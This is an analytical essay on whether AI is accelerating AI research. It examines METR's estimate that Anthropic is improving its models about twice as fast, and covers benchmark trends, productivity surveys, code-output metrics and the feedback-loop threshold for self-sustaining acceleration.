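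AI progress has already had one jump of this size without much help from AI systems doing research. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend of the best models' capability scores in April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.95, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. Even in February 2025, Cunningham and colleagues note, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. The most likely explanation is a change in training methods, especially the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. However, the estimated break comes a few months before those models. According to Todd, outside estimates in the spring of 2026 still put Anthropic's newest model on the faster trend that began in 2024. So the earlier speed-up seems to have been a step to a higher pace, which then held steady for about two years.

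Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, by contrast interprets METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic as a sign that runaway acceleration is already in its early to middle stages. Linch argues that the doubling understates AI's effect on the research work itself. AI assistance directly speeds up only that work, not the supply of chips or data, and extra research work has steep diminishing returns. For the overall pace to double, AI must have made the research work far more than twice as fast.

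The argument is sound, but it concerns the size of the gain, not whether the gain will compound. The steep diminishing returns also weaken the case for a runaway process. If progress is proportional to labour^0.55, as in Greenblatt's model, doubling progress through labour alone takes 3.5 times as much labour. Doubling it again would take another 3.5-fold increase, which the next generation of AI would have to supply.

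### Several causes grow together

The early 2026 essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 had a temporary cause, the expansion of reinforcement learning. METR had originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but for models from those two years they doubled about every three and a half months. Because reinforcement learning had used only a small share of compute, companies could expand it much faster than their total compute, but not for long.

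Suppose a company's training compute quadruples every year and reinforcement learning starts with 2 per cent of it. If the company increases reinforcement learning compute 20-fold a year, the share rises to 10 per cent after one year and 50 per cent after two. In the third year, reinforcement learning compute can grow eightfold at most, even if it takes up all the training compute. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total, which is fourfold a year.

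The essay predicted that time horizons would return to the seven-month trend in 2026 or 2027. Even a temporary boost like this leaves a permanent gain, because two years on the faster trend made time horizons about ten times as long as they would have been on the slower one. But anyone who extrapolated the faster trend would have overestimated later progress, and it would also have been a mistake to attribute that trend to AI improving itself.

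A reader of the essay pointed out that the horizons for 80 per cent success already appeared to have returned to the slower slope, while those for 50 per cent did not. The two sets of horizons had previously risen together. So the same models supported different conclusions, depending on the success rate chosen.

The slowdown had not arrived at Anthropic by October 2026, since METR found the company improving faster than before. But that could also have more than one cause. In May, Todd considered four explanations for the strong results of Mythos, the company's newest model at the time:

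- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up. Compared with the company's own earlier models, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two. Compared with other companies' models, it was roughly on trend, because Anthropic had been behind.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large, and the company couldn't repeat such an increase every few months.
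- AI was learning general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that help with tasks of any length.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were making progress three times as fast.

Only the last of these is the research loop. Todd found the first two most plausible but thought it was too early to tell, and suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. METR's later study covers a full year, which makes a fluke much less likely but doesn't rule out a mixture of the other three.

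Spending on training data may also speed up model releases. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) suggests that the biggest reason for faster releases may be the industry that makes practice tasks for reinforcement learning, now worth $10 billion. Its companies hire experts to design simulated workplaces with documents, an assignment and criteria for success, and AI companies buy these by the thousand. AI agents now help build them. A better practice task can therefore come from more money, better AI or both, and its effect on the next model looks the same in each case.

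Outsiders can't check how METR separated these causes, because Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, as Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much productivity rises when researchers get a more capable model. Repeating the trial for each new model would also show whether the gains were growing.

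### The choice of scale can change the shape

Even if everyone agreed on which AI systems were better, they would have no natural scale for measuring how much better. Ord gives the example of chess. Elo ratings are based on the logarithm of playing strength, so a computer that gains the same number of rating points every year improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent.

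A change of scale can even turn acceleration into deceleration. Here is one invented chess program measured both ways.

| Year | Odds of beating a fixed opponent | Gain in odds | Elo lead over that opponent | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | | 0 | |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 3 | 241 | 241 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 | 382 | 141 |
| 3 | 16 to 1 | 7 | 482 | 100 |

Scores for general AI capability have the same problem. Ho and colleagues' method, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The spacing of models along the scale depends partly on an assumption about how benchmark results rise with capability, and a different assumption could change the shape of the trend. Ho and colleagues also set the zero point and the size of a unit by convention, but this is harmless because stretching the whole scale evenly doesn't change whether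 progress has doubled.

They also found that their score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The trend for the best models was a steady gain of 0.55 points a year, which corresponds to the time horizon growing 7.6-fold a year. The same progress therefore looks like a straight line when plotted as the score and a steep upward curve when plotted as the time horizon.

The evidence for acceleration is clearest when it holds on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm of a measure is accelerating, so is the measure itself, but a measure can accelerate when its logarithm doesn't. Ord shows that taking the logarithm doesn't affect whether a quantity reaches infinity in finite time, so the choice of scale matters less for that question than for whether growth is faster than exponential. Algorithmic efficiency is easier to interpret than a capability score because compute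 has a natural unit.

Some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If an AI system goes from making one mistake in 100 steps to one in 10,000, its success rate per step rises only from 99 to 99.99 per cent, but the average number of steps between mistakes rises 100-fold. With perfect reliability, that average would be infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would complete every task of the kind METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience. Time horizons could therefore bend sharply upwards because AI systems were making fewer mistakes, even if AI research was not speeding up.

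### Gains may be narrow

Cunningham and colleagues think that narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, and expect the gains to be concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics. Li, Gao and colleagues give an example in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026). On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check, and three were withdrawn the next day because of a sign error. Work that a computer can't check could be progressing much more slowly at the same time.

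Scores on benchmarks with clear answers could therefore accelerate even if AI were hardly improving at less well-defined work. If AI research depends on such work, the acceleration is temporary. If it doesn't, algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating after the acceleration in broad capabilities ends. Ord adds that even unlimited compute might not make current kinds of AI good at work whose quality nobody can score reliably.

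Narrow progress can also spread. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system built to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while in use. Either discovery would help with almost everything. They call their division between narrow and broad capabilities a strong simplification. Early on, no one could tell from benchmark scores alone whether such a discovery was coming.

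### How soon would strong feedback show itself?

The ambiguity lasts longer when feedback is weak, because strong feedback would soon produce an obvious acceleration. If efficiency initially triples each year, its growth rate doubles in about 11 months at a total elasticity of 1.5, in 2.3 years at 1.2 and in 4.6 years at 1.1. Two years without a clear acceleration would therefore be good evidence against an elasticity of 1.5, but would do little to rule out 1.1.

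A sudden change of pace is fairly quick to detect. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with moderate noise, it could detect a sudden doubling in the rate of capability improvement within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm, on average, in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration. Even if the method never missed an acceleration, an alarm would raise the probability of one from, say, 20 per cent to only about 40 per cent. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to decide what to investigate further. Because it compares two straight lines, it can show that progress is faster than before but not whether it is still speeding up.

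Telling compounding growth from steady growth takes longer. In the model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive at random times, but more often as capability rises. They assume a total elasticity of 1.39 and an initial pace equivalent to doubling capability every 4.5 months. Their assumptions also favour the observer, who sees each improvement and knows both the initial rate and exactly how fast it would rise if progress were compounding. The table shows how long the observer must wait to have at most a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction. The last column gives the average time left before capability reaches infinity in the model.

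| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average wait | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The reply therefore holds when strong feedback works through many small improvements, because an ideal observer could recognise it with more than half of the time still left. It fails when progress comes in a few large jumps, because the timing of each jump depends heavily on chance, and little time is left to act once the evidence is clear.

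At a total elasticity of 1.1, the same formula gives a wait of about 18 months for improvements of 1 per cent, and about four years for doublings. Weak feedback also leaves more time to respond. With improvements of 1 per cent, nearly four years would remain after the observer reached a conclusion.

Real observers would need longer because they see finished models and published results instead of every improvement, and they have to estimate the initial rate from the same noisy data. Li and colleagues expect that not knowing this rate would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60 per cent, though they have not proved it. They prove that if the feedback could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations is enough to detect it reliably, because a weak enough acceleration is almost identical to steady growth.

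## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, released on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

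Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, most of it not public. The main public evidence is a trend in benchmark scores.

### The trend in benchmark scores

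METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's other estimates show how much the result depends on the method.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
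| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95 per cent interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty, which affects how far apart the models' scores are. Changing that assumption moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

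METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its models' earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the scores a poor guide to its progress.

Benchmarks also stop being informative when models get nearly everything right. METR notes that this is happening to Anthropic's benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR and likewise found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

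### The baseline and the unreleased models

The doubling is relative to METR's baseline, which covers the 19 months up to October 2025, not just the 12 months mentioned in Cotra's summary. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of the baseline period, so some of the doubling may be a return to a more normal pace.

However, the baseline already includes most of the industry's earlier acceleration from reasoning models, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in three of four capability measures. The arrival of those models alone therefore can't easily explain why Anthropic later sped up further, although Anthropic may have adopted some of the new methods later than its rivals.

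The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the trend. Based on public releases alone, Mythos Preview could plausibly have been a one-time jump that left the underlying trend unchanged. Anthropic's leading models had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of extra progress. Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, matched the earlier trend.

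A single jump of 5.8 points would increase one year's gain by about 43 per cent, well short of doubling it. METR also had scores for newer models that Anthropic had not released, and it dated each by when it became available to most employees. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), including these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-off jump.

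METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, nor did it ask to. It relied on the company's scores.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Other possible causes include more staff, more experimental compute and better research methods developed without AI. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

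The 80 per cent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". One researcher's account suggests how AI could do this. Researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and they now try far more ideas with AI's help.

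The speedup still comes mostly from AI helping people. METR reported that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and no sign of strongly diminishing returns. Outsiders can't assess that finding because Anthropic redacted the details. Anthropic also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and forecasts, which are among the figures outsiders would most need to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could speed up competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several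 plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

The process gives other reasons for caution. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and improving capabilities. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions.

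Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, whose model of research progress appears in several of these estimates, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result therefore does not seem to be simply a case of researchers finding what they expected.

### What Anthropic told the public

METR also reviewed Anthropic's own reports on the risks of automating research. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It considered the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also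 said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

The August report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

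METR saw a less definite private version of the report, with a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

Anthropic's public risk report described the acceleration as "not yet a factor of 2", while the company's estimate was 1.97. No one can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish the two numbers, and readers could not have known the estimate was so close to 2, because the same phrase could describe a factor of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)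 agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Why the numbers differ so much

Estimates of AI's effect at Anthropic range from 2 to 12, largely because they measure different things.

| Quantity | Period | Compared with no AI, or with before |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | April to June 2026 | 8 times |
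| Output, by employees' own estimate | March 2026 | 4 times |
| Speed at their own work, by employees' own estimate | October 2026 | 12 times |
| Research uplift from coding agents, by Kwa's estimate | April to June 2026 | about 2.5 times |
| Pace of model improvement, by METR's estimate | October 2026 | about 2 times |

A large gain at one stage of research can produce only a small gain overall. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) cites the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses AI to search for better algorithms. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, but total training time fell by only 1 per cent because that calculation was a small part of the work.

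### From code to research

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In a note titled *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, works out what an eightfold increase in code implies for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half. In a simple model where the two kinds of work matter equally, research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8.

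This model sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other research work to 1. The true value is unknown, but Kwa found that it hardly matters.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift comes out about the same whether extra code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding once AI makes it quick. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, which leaves them many more hours for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

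That is partly a coincidence. For values of σ near 1, changing σ alters the logarithm of the uplift by approximately:

β × (1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

Here M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. The expression in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be very close to this, but the value of σ would have mattered a lot if its engineers had been merging 30 times as much code.

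Kwa also considers the possibility that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

A bigger problem is that lines of code written with AI may be worth less. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code (interval 1.2 to 2.6) for the same kind of task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is inflated by that factor, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate of the uplift drops to around 2.

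Some of the code also does things that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa mentions a tool that METR staff built to draw all the dependencies between tasks in a project. Anthropic gives a more valuable example: Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But without AI the company would probably not have done the work at all, so the time saved overstates what it gained.

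Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, objects to drawing a strong conclusion from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the increase in useful code is closer to 2.5-fold. The square-root rule then gives an uplift of only about 1.6. Kwa still thinks an uplift above 2 is more likely, and gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. The basic estimate of 2.8 leaves out any help with work other than coding, and would rise to 3.2 if AI made that work 1.3 times as productive.

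### Completing research tasks

Task success is a better measure of useful work than the amount of code, but it depends on how success is judged. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, counting a task as successful if the agent clearly finished it without needing correction. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark. Those agents were older than the ones in use by autumn, but tests can miss the same kinds of fault in newer agents' work.

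Claude is especially strong when the goal is fixed and easy to measure. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speed-ups of real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

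In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

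Choosing what to do next remains harder for AI. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the human researcher in 64 per cent of 129 cases, but Anthropic had picked those cases because the researcher was about to take a detour. In another 127 cases where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude can therefore often improve on a poor decision, but the 64 per cent figure doesn't show that it has better judgement than the researchers.

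Doubling the success rate on single tasks doesn't double research output. Suppose the share of tasks that agents complete without help rises from 25 to 50 per cent, and a project consists of four such tasks, each with the same, independent chance of success. Agents would finish the project without help about 0.4 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 6.3 per cent at the higher one. Fully automated projects would become 16 times as common but would still be rare. In practice, a researcher steps in when an agent fails, so the gain depends on how long it takes to notice and fix the failure.

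### Feeling faster

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers a series of tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

That result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, which are far more capable, and some of the slowdown came from inexperience with AI. It is still a good reason to be careful with self-reports. The experiment has become hard to repeat. Kwa says that METR could not run a proper trial because it would require developers to do some of their tasks without AI, and they had come to strongly prefer working with it.

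METR has since turned to surveys. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI, and tried to separate speed from value (METR 2026). Speed is how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, while value is how much more useful the person's work is overall with AI. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of two days. If the display adds little to the project, the gain in speed is large but the gain in value is small.

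The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in value, depending on how METR phrased the question. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

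In a March poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a fourfold gain very unlikely if it means AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

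The twelvefold figure from October is an average from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji on the company's Slack. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, a researcher who works 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run, and some of those experiments will find nothing useful.

### From research work to better models

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to the research uplift it would require. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to provide half of the growth in effective training compute, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithmic efficiency then has to grow three times as fast as before for total growth to double.

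If labour and experimental compute matter equally in research, and experimental compute continues on its previous trend, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times (3²) as much research labour. Cotra makes slightly looser assumptions about how much faster algorithms must improve, which gives a range of about 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Cotra then raises the estimate to around 10, because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need more help from AI just to maintain it. The estimate of around 10 is close to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls, but the calculation is so sensitive to its inputs that the match means little. The table applies the equal-shares assumptions to other values of the overall speed-up and leaves out the adjustment for harder discoveries.

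| Speed-up in overall progress due to AI | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Research uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Speed-ups from 1.3 to 3 would not have surprised METR, but the research uplifts needed at the two ends of that range differ almost tenfold. The row for 1.8 shows the case where AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling. Extra experimental compute would also reduce the uplift needed, as Tadepalli argued about Anthropic's acceleration. If AI doubled overall progress while the company also had twice the experimental compute expected from its old growth path, the uplift needed would fall from 9 to 4.5.

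Kwa's estimate from the spring implies a smaller acceleration than METR found in the autumn. In Greenblatt's model, a research uplift of 2.5 to 2.8 makes algorithmic progress about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. If algorithms provide half of overall growth, overall progress is then about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The gap could be because AI's help grew a lot between spring and autumn, because AI helped with much more than coding, or because METR's central estimate is too high. The first two explanations would fit the code figures, which rose steeply from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times at the start of 2026 and 8 times in the spring.

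### Are discoveries coming faster outside the companies?

If AI is a powerful research tool, it should also increase the rate of discovery in fields with public records. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for changes since January in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

The change is clearest in cybersecurity, where researchers report flaws that attackers could exploit.

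| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in part of 2026 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36, to 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39, to 5 August | 18, and possibly 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342, to 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, to 11 August | 26 |

AI is credited with much of the rise in vulnerabilities found in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used open-source projects, but with only a small part of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft. Its actual share could be higher, since people may not always mention that they used AI. Companies may also have increased their spending on conventional searches for vulnerabilities because they feared what attackers could do with AI.

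Reports of severe flaws also generally grew less than reports overall. In one database, the number of known flaws grew by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers had exploited grew by only 10 per cent. But attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the second figure may still catch up.

In mathematics, the evidence in August pointed to some acceleration, though it was hard to measure. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but not every paper contains a discovery. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions. Solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had become more frequent, but the rate had already risen in 2024, and the study found no explanation for that earlier rise.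 OpenAI's release in October of the 722 manuscripts that Li and colleagues describe has since strengthened the case for acceleration.

The study found no clear acceleration in the third field, which is the closest to AI research. It tracked seven measures of algorithmic progress, such as the time needed to train a small language model and the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware. Stockfish was still gaining about 50 rating points a year, and only one change to its main code was credited to a language model, a change that made the program 0.6 per cent faster. An AI system set a new record for training an image classifier quickly, cutting the previous best time of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, but people had made improvements of that size before.

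The lack of acceleration is surprising, because a program can score solutions to these problems and AI usually does well at such work. In January, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a simple model and very little computing power to improve on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried. The seven problems in the study may be unusually hard for AI, or people may have spent far less on applying AI to them than on finding security flaws.

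Secrecy could also explain why the public record looks different from METR's findings at Anthropic. A company that finds a way to train its models with less compute has good reason to hide it. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make its models generate text over 15 per cent more efficiently, but outsiders can't tell how many similar gains companies keep to themselves. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with building advanced language models. The public record is therefore only weak evidence of how fast algorithms are improving inside the leading companies.

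## Is the speed-up strong enough to sustain itself?

A company can double its pace of research with AI's help and still be far from self-sustaining acceleration. Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on how much each further gain in capability adds to research productivity. If it adds enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each advance comes sooner than the last. If it adds less, progress keeps its higher pace only while the company keeps adding staff and chips.

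### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on this in September 2026, two months before METR published its findings about Anthropic. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort, including experimental compute, when the best model gains one ECI point. The product is the software term from the condition that includes money.

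The paper sets r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. Doubling effective training compute adds about 4.5 points, and tripling it adds about 7.

Suppose better algorithms triple efficiency, which raises the ECI by only 7 points. If r is 1, the remaining ideas are now so much harder to find that progress slows unless research effort also triples. The 7-point gain therefore has to triple research effort, which works out to about 15 per cent per point, the paper's threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

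### Why the estimate of 9 per cent is probably too high

Nobody has measured u directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly, starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that point, studies had not yet shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold. A fourfold rise over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point, which makes the software term 0.56. For that term to reach 1, the same 16 points would have had to multiply research effort by almost 12.

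Anthropic acknowledges that the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The survey also asked about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the gain in output and the gain in capability are for different models.

Staff output is also only part of research effort. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. For a company that minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so a fourfold gain in labour would multiply research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is a gain of 3 per cent per ECI point, which lowers the software term to about 0.19.

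The paper also suggests another way to estimate u, but doesn't complete the calculation. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth the same as having 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the same model. We get u by multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Even at 30 per cent, that share would have to exceed half for u to meet the threshold. The inputs come from separate studies of different tasks and older models, so this is weak evidence about the level of u. It does suggest why u might be rising, since companies are spending a fast-growing share of their research compute on AI researchers.

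The value of r matters just as much. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold drops to 8 per cent per point, so an estimate of 9 per cent would exceed it. The paper also cites Anson Ho's estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise r to about 2.1. But using the calibration's value of 6.5, tenfold growth in efficiency and fourfold growth in training compute would add about 24 ECI points a year. Before the recent acceleration, Anthropic's models were gaining about 14 points a year on the company's own version of the index. Threefold growth in efficiency, with the same growth in compute, would add 16 points a year, which is closer to that rate.

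Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was below the threshold, but they expect u to be increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What METR's doubling adds

In the paper's equations, a loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. If u stays constant and outside inputs keep growing at their old rates, the loop eventually multiplies the overall pace by 1 ÷ (1 − the software term). The table assumes r is 1.

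| Rise in research effort per ECI point | Software term | Eventual pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 0.20 | 1.2 times |
| 6 per cent | 0.39 | 1.6 times |
| 9 per cent | 0.59 | 2.4 times |
| 12 per cent | 0.78 | 4.5 times |
| 14 per cent | 0.91 | 11 times |
| 16 per cent | 1.04 | no limit |

A feedback loop half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself would double the pace of progress, which is the speed-up METR found at Anthropic. A stronger loop would also pass through a doubling before speeding up further, so a doubling alone doesn't show how strong the loop is.

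*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the loop into three stages and considers what METR's findings imply for each. The stage from capability to research labour is the most informative. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of ECI points in one year, and this produced more extra labour than Davidson had expected from a gain of that size, so the stage now looks much stronger to him.

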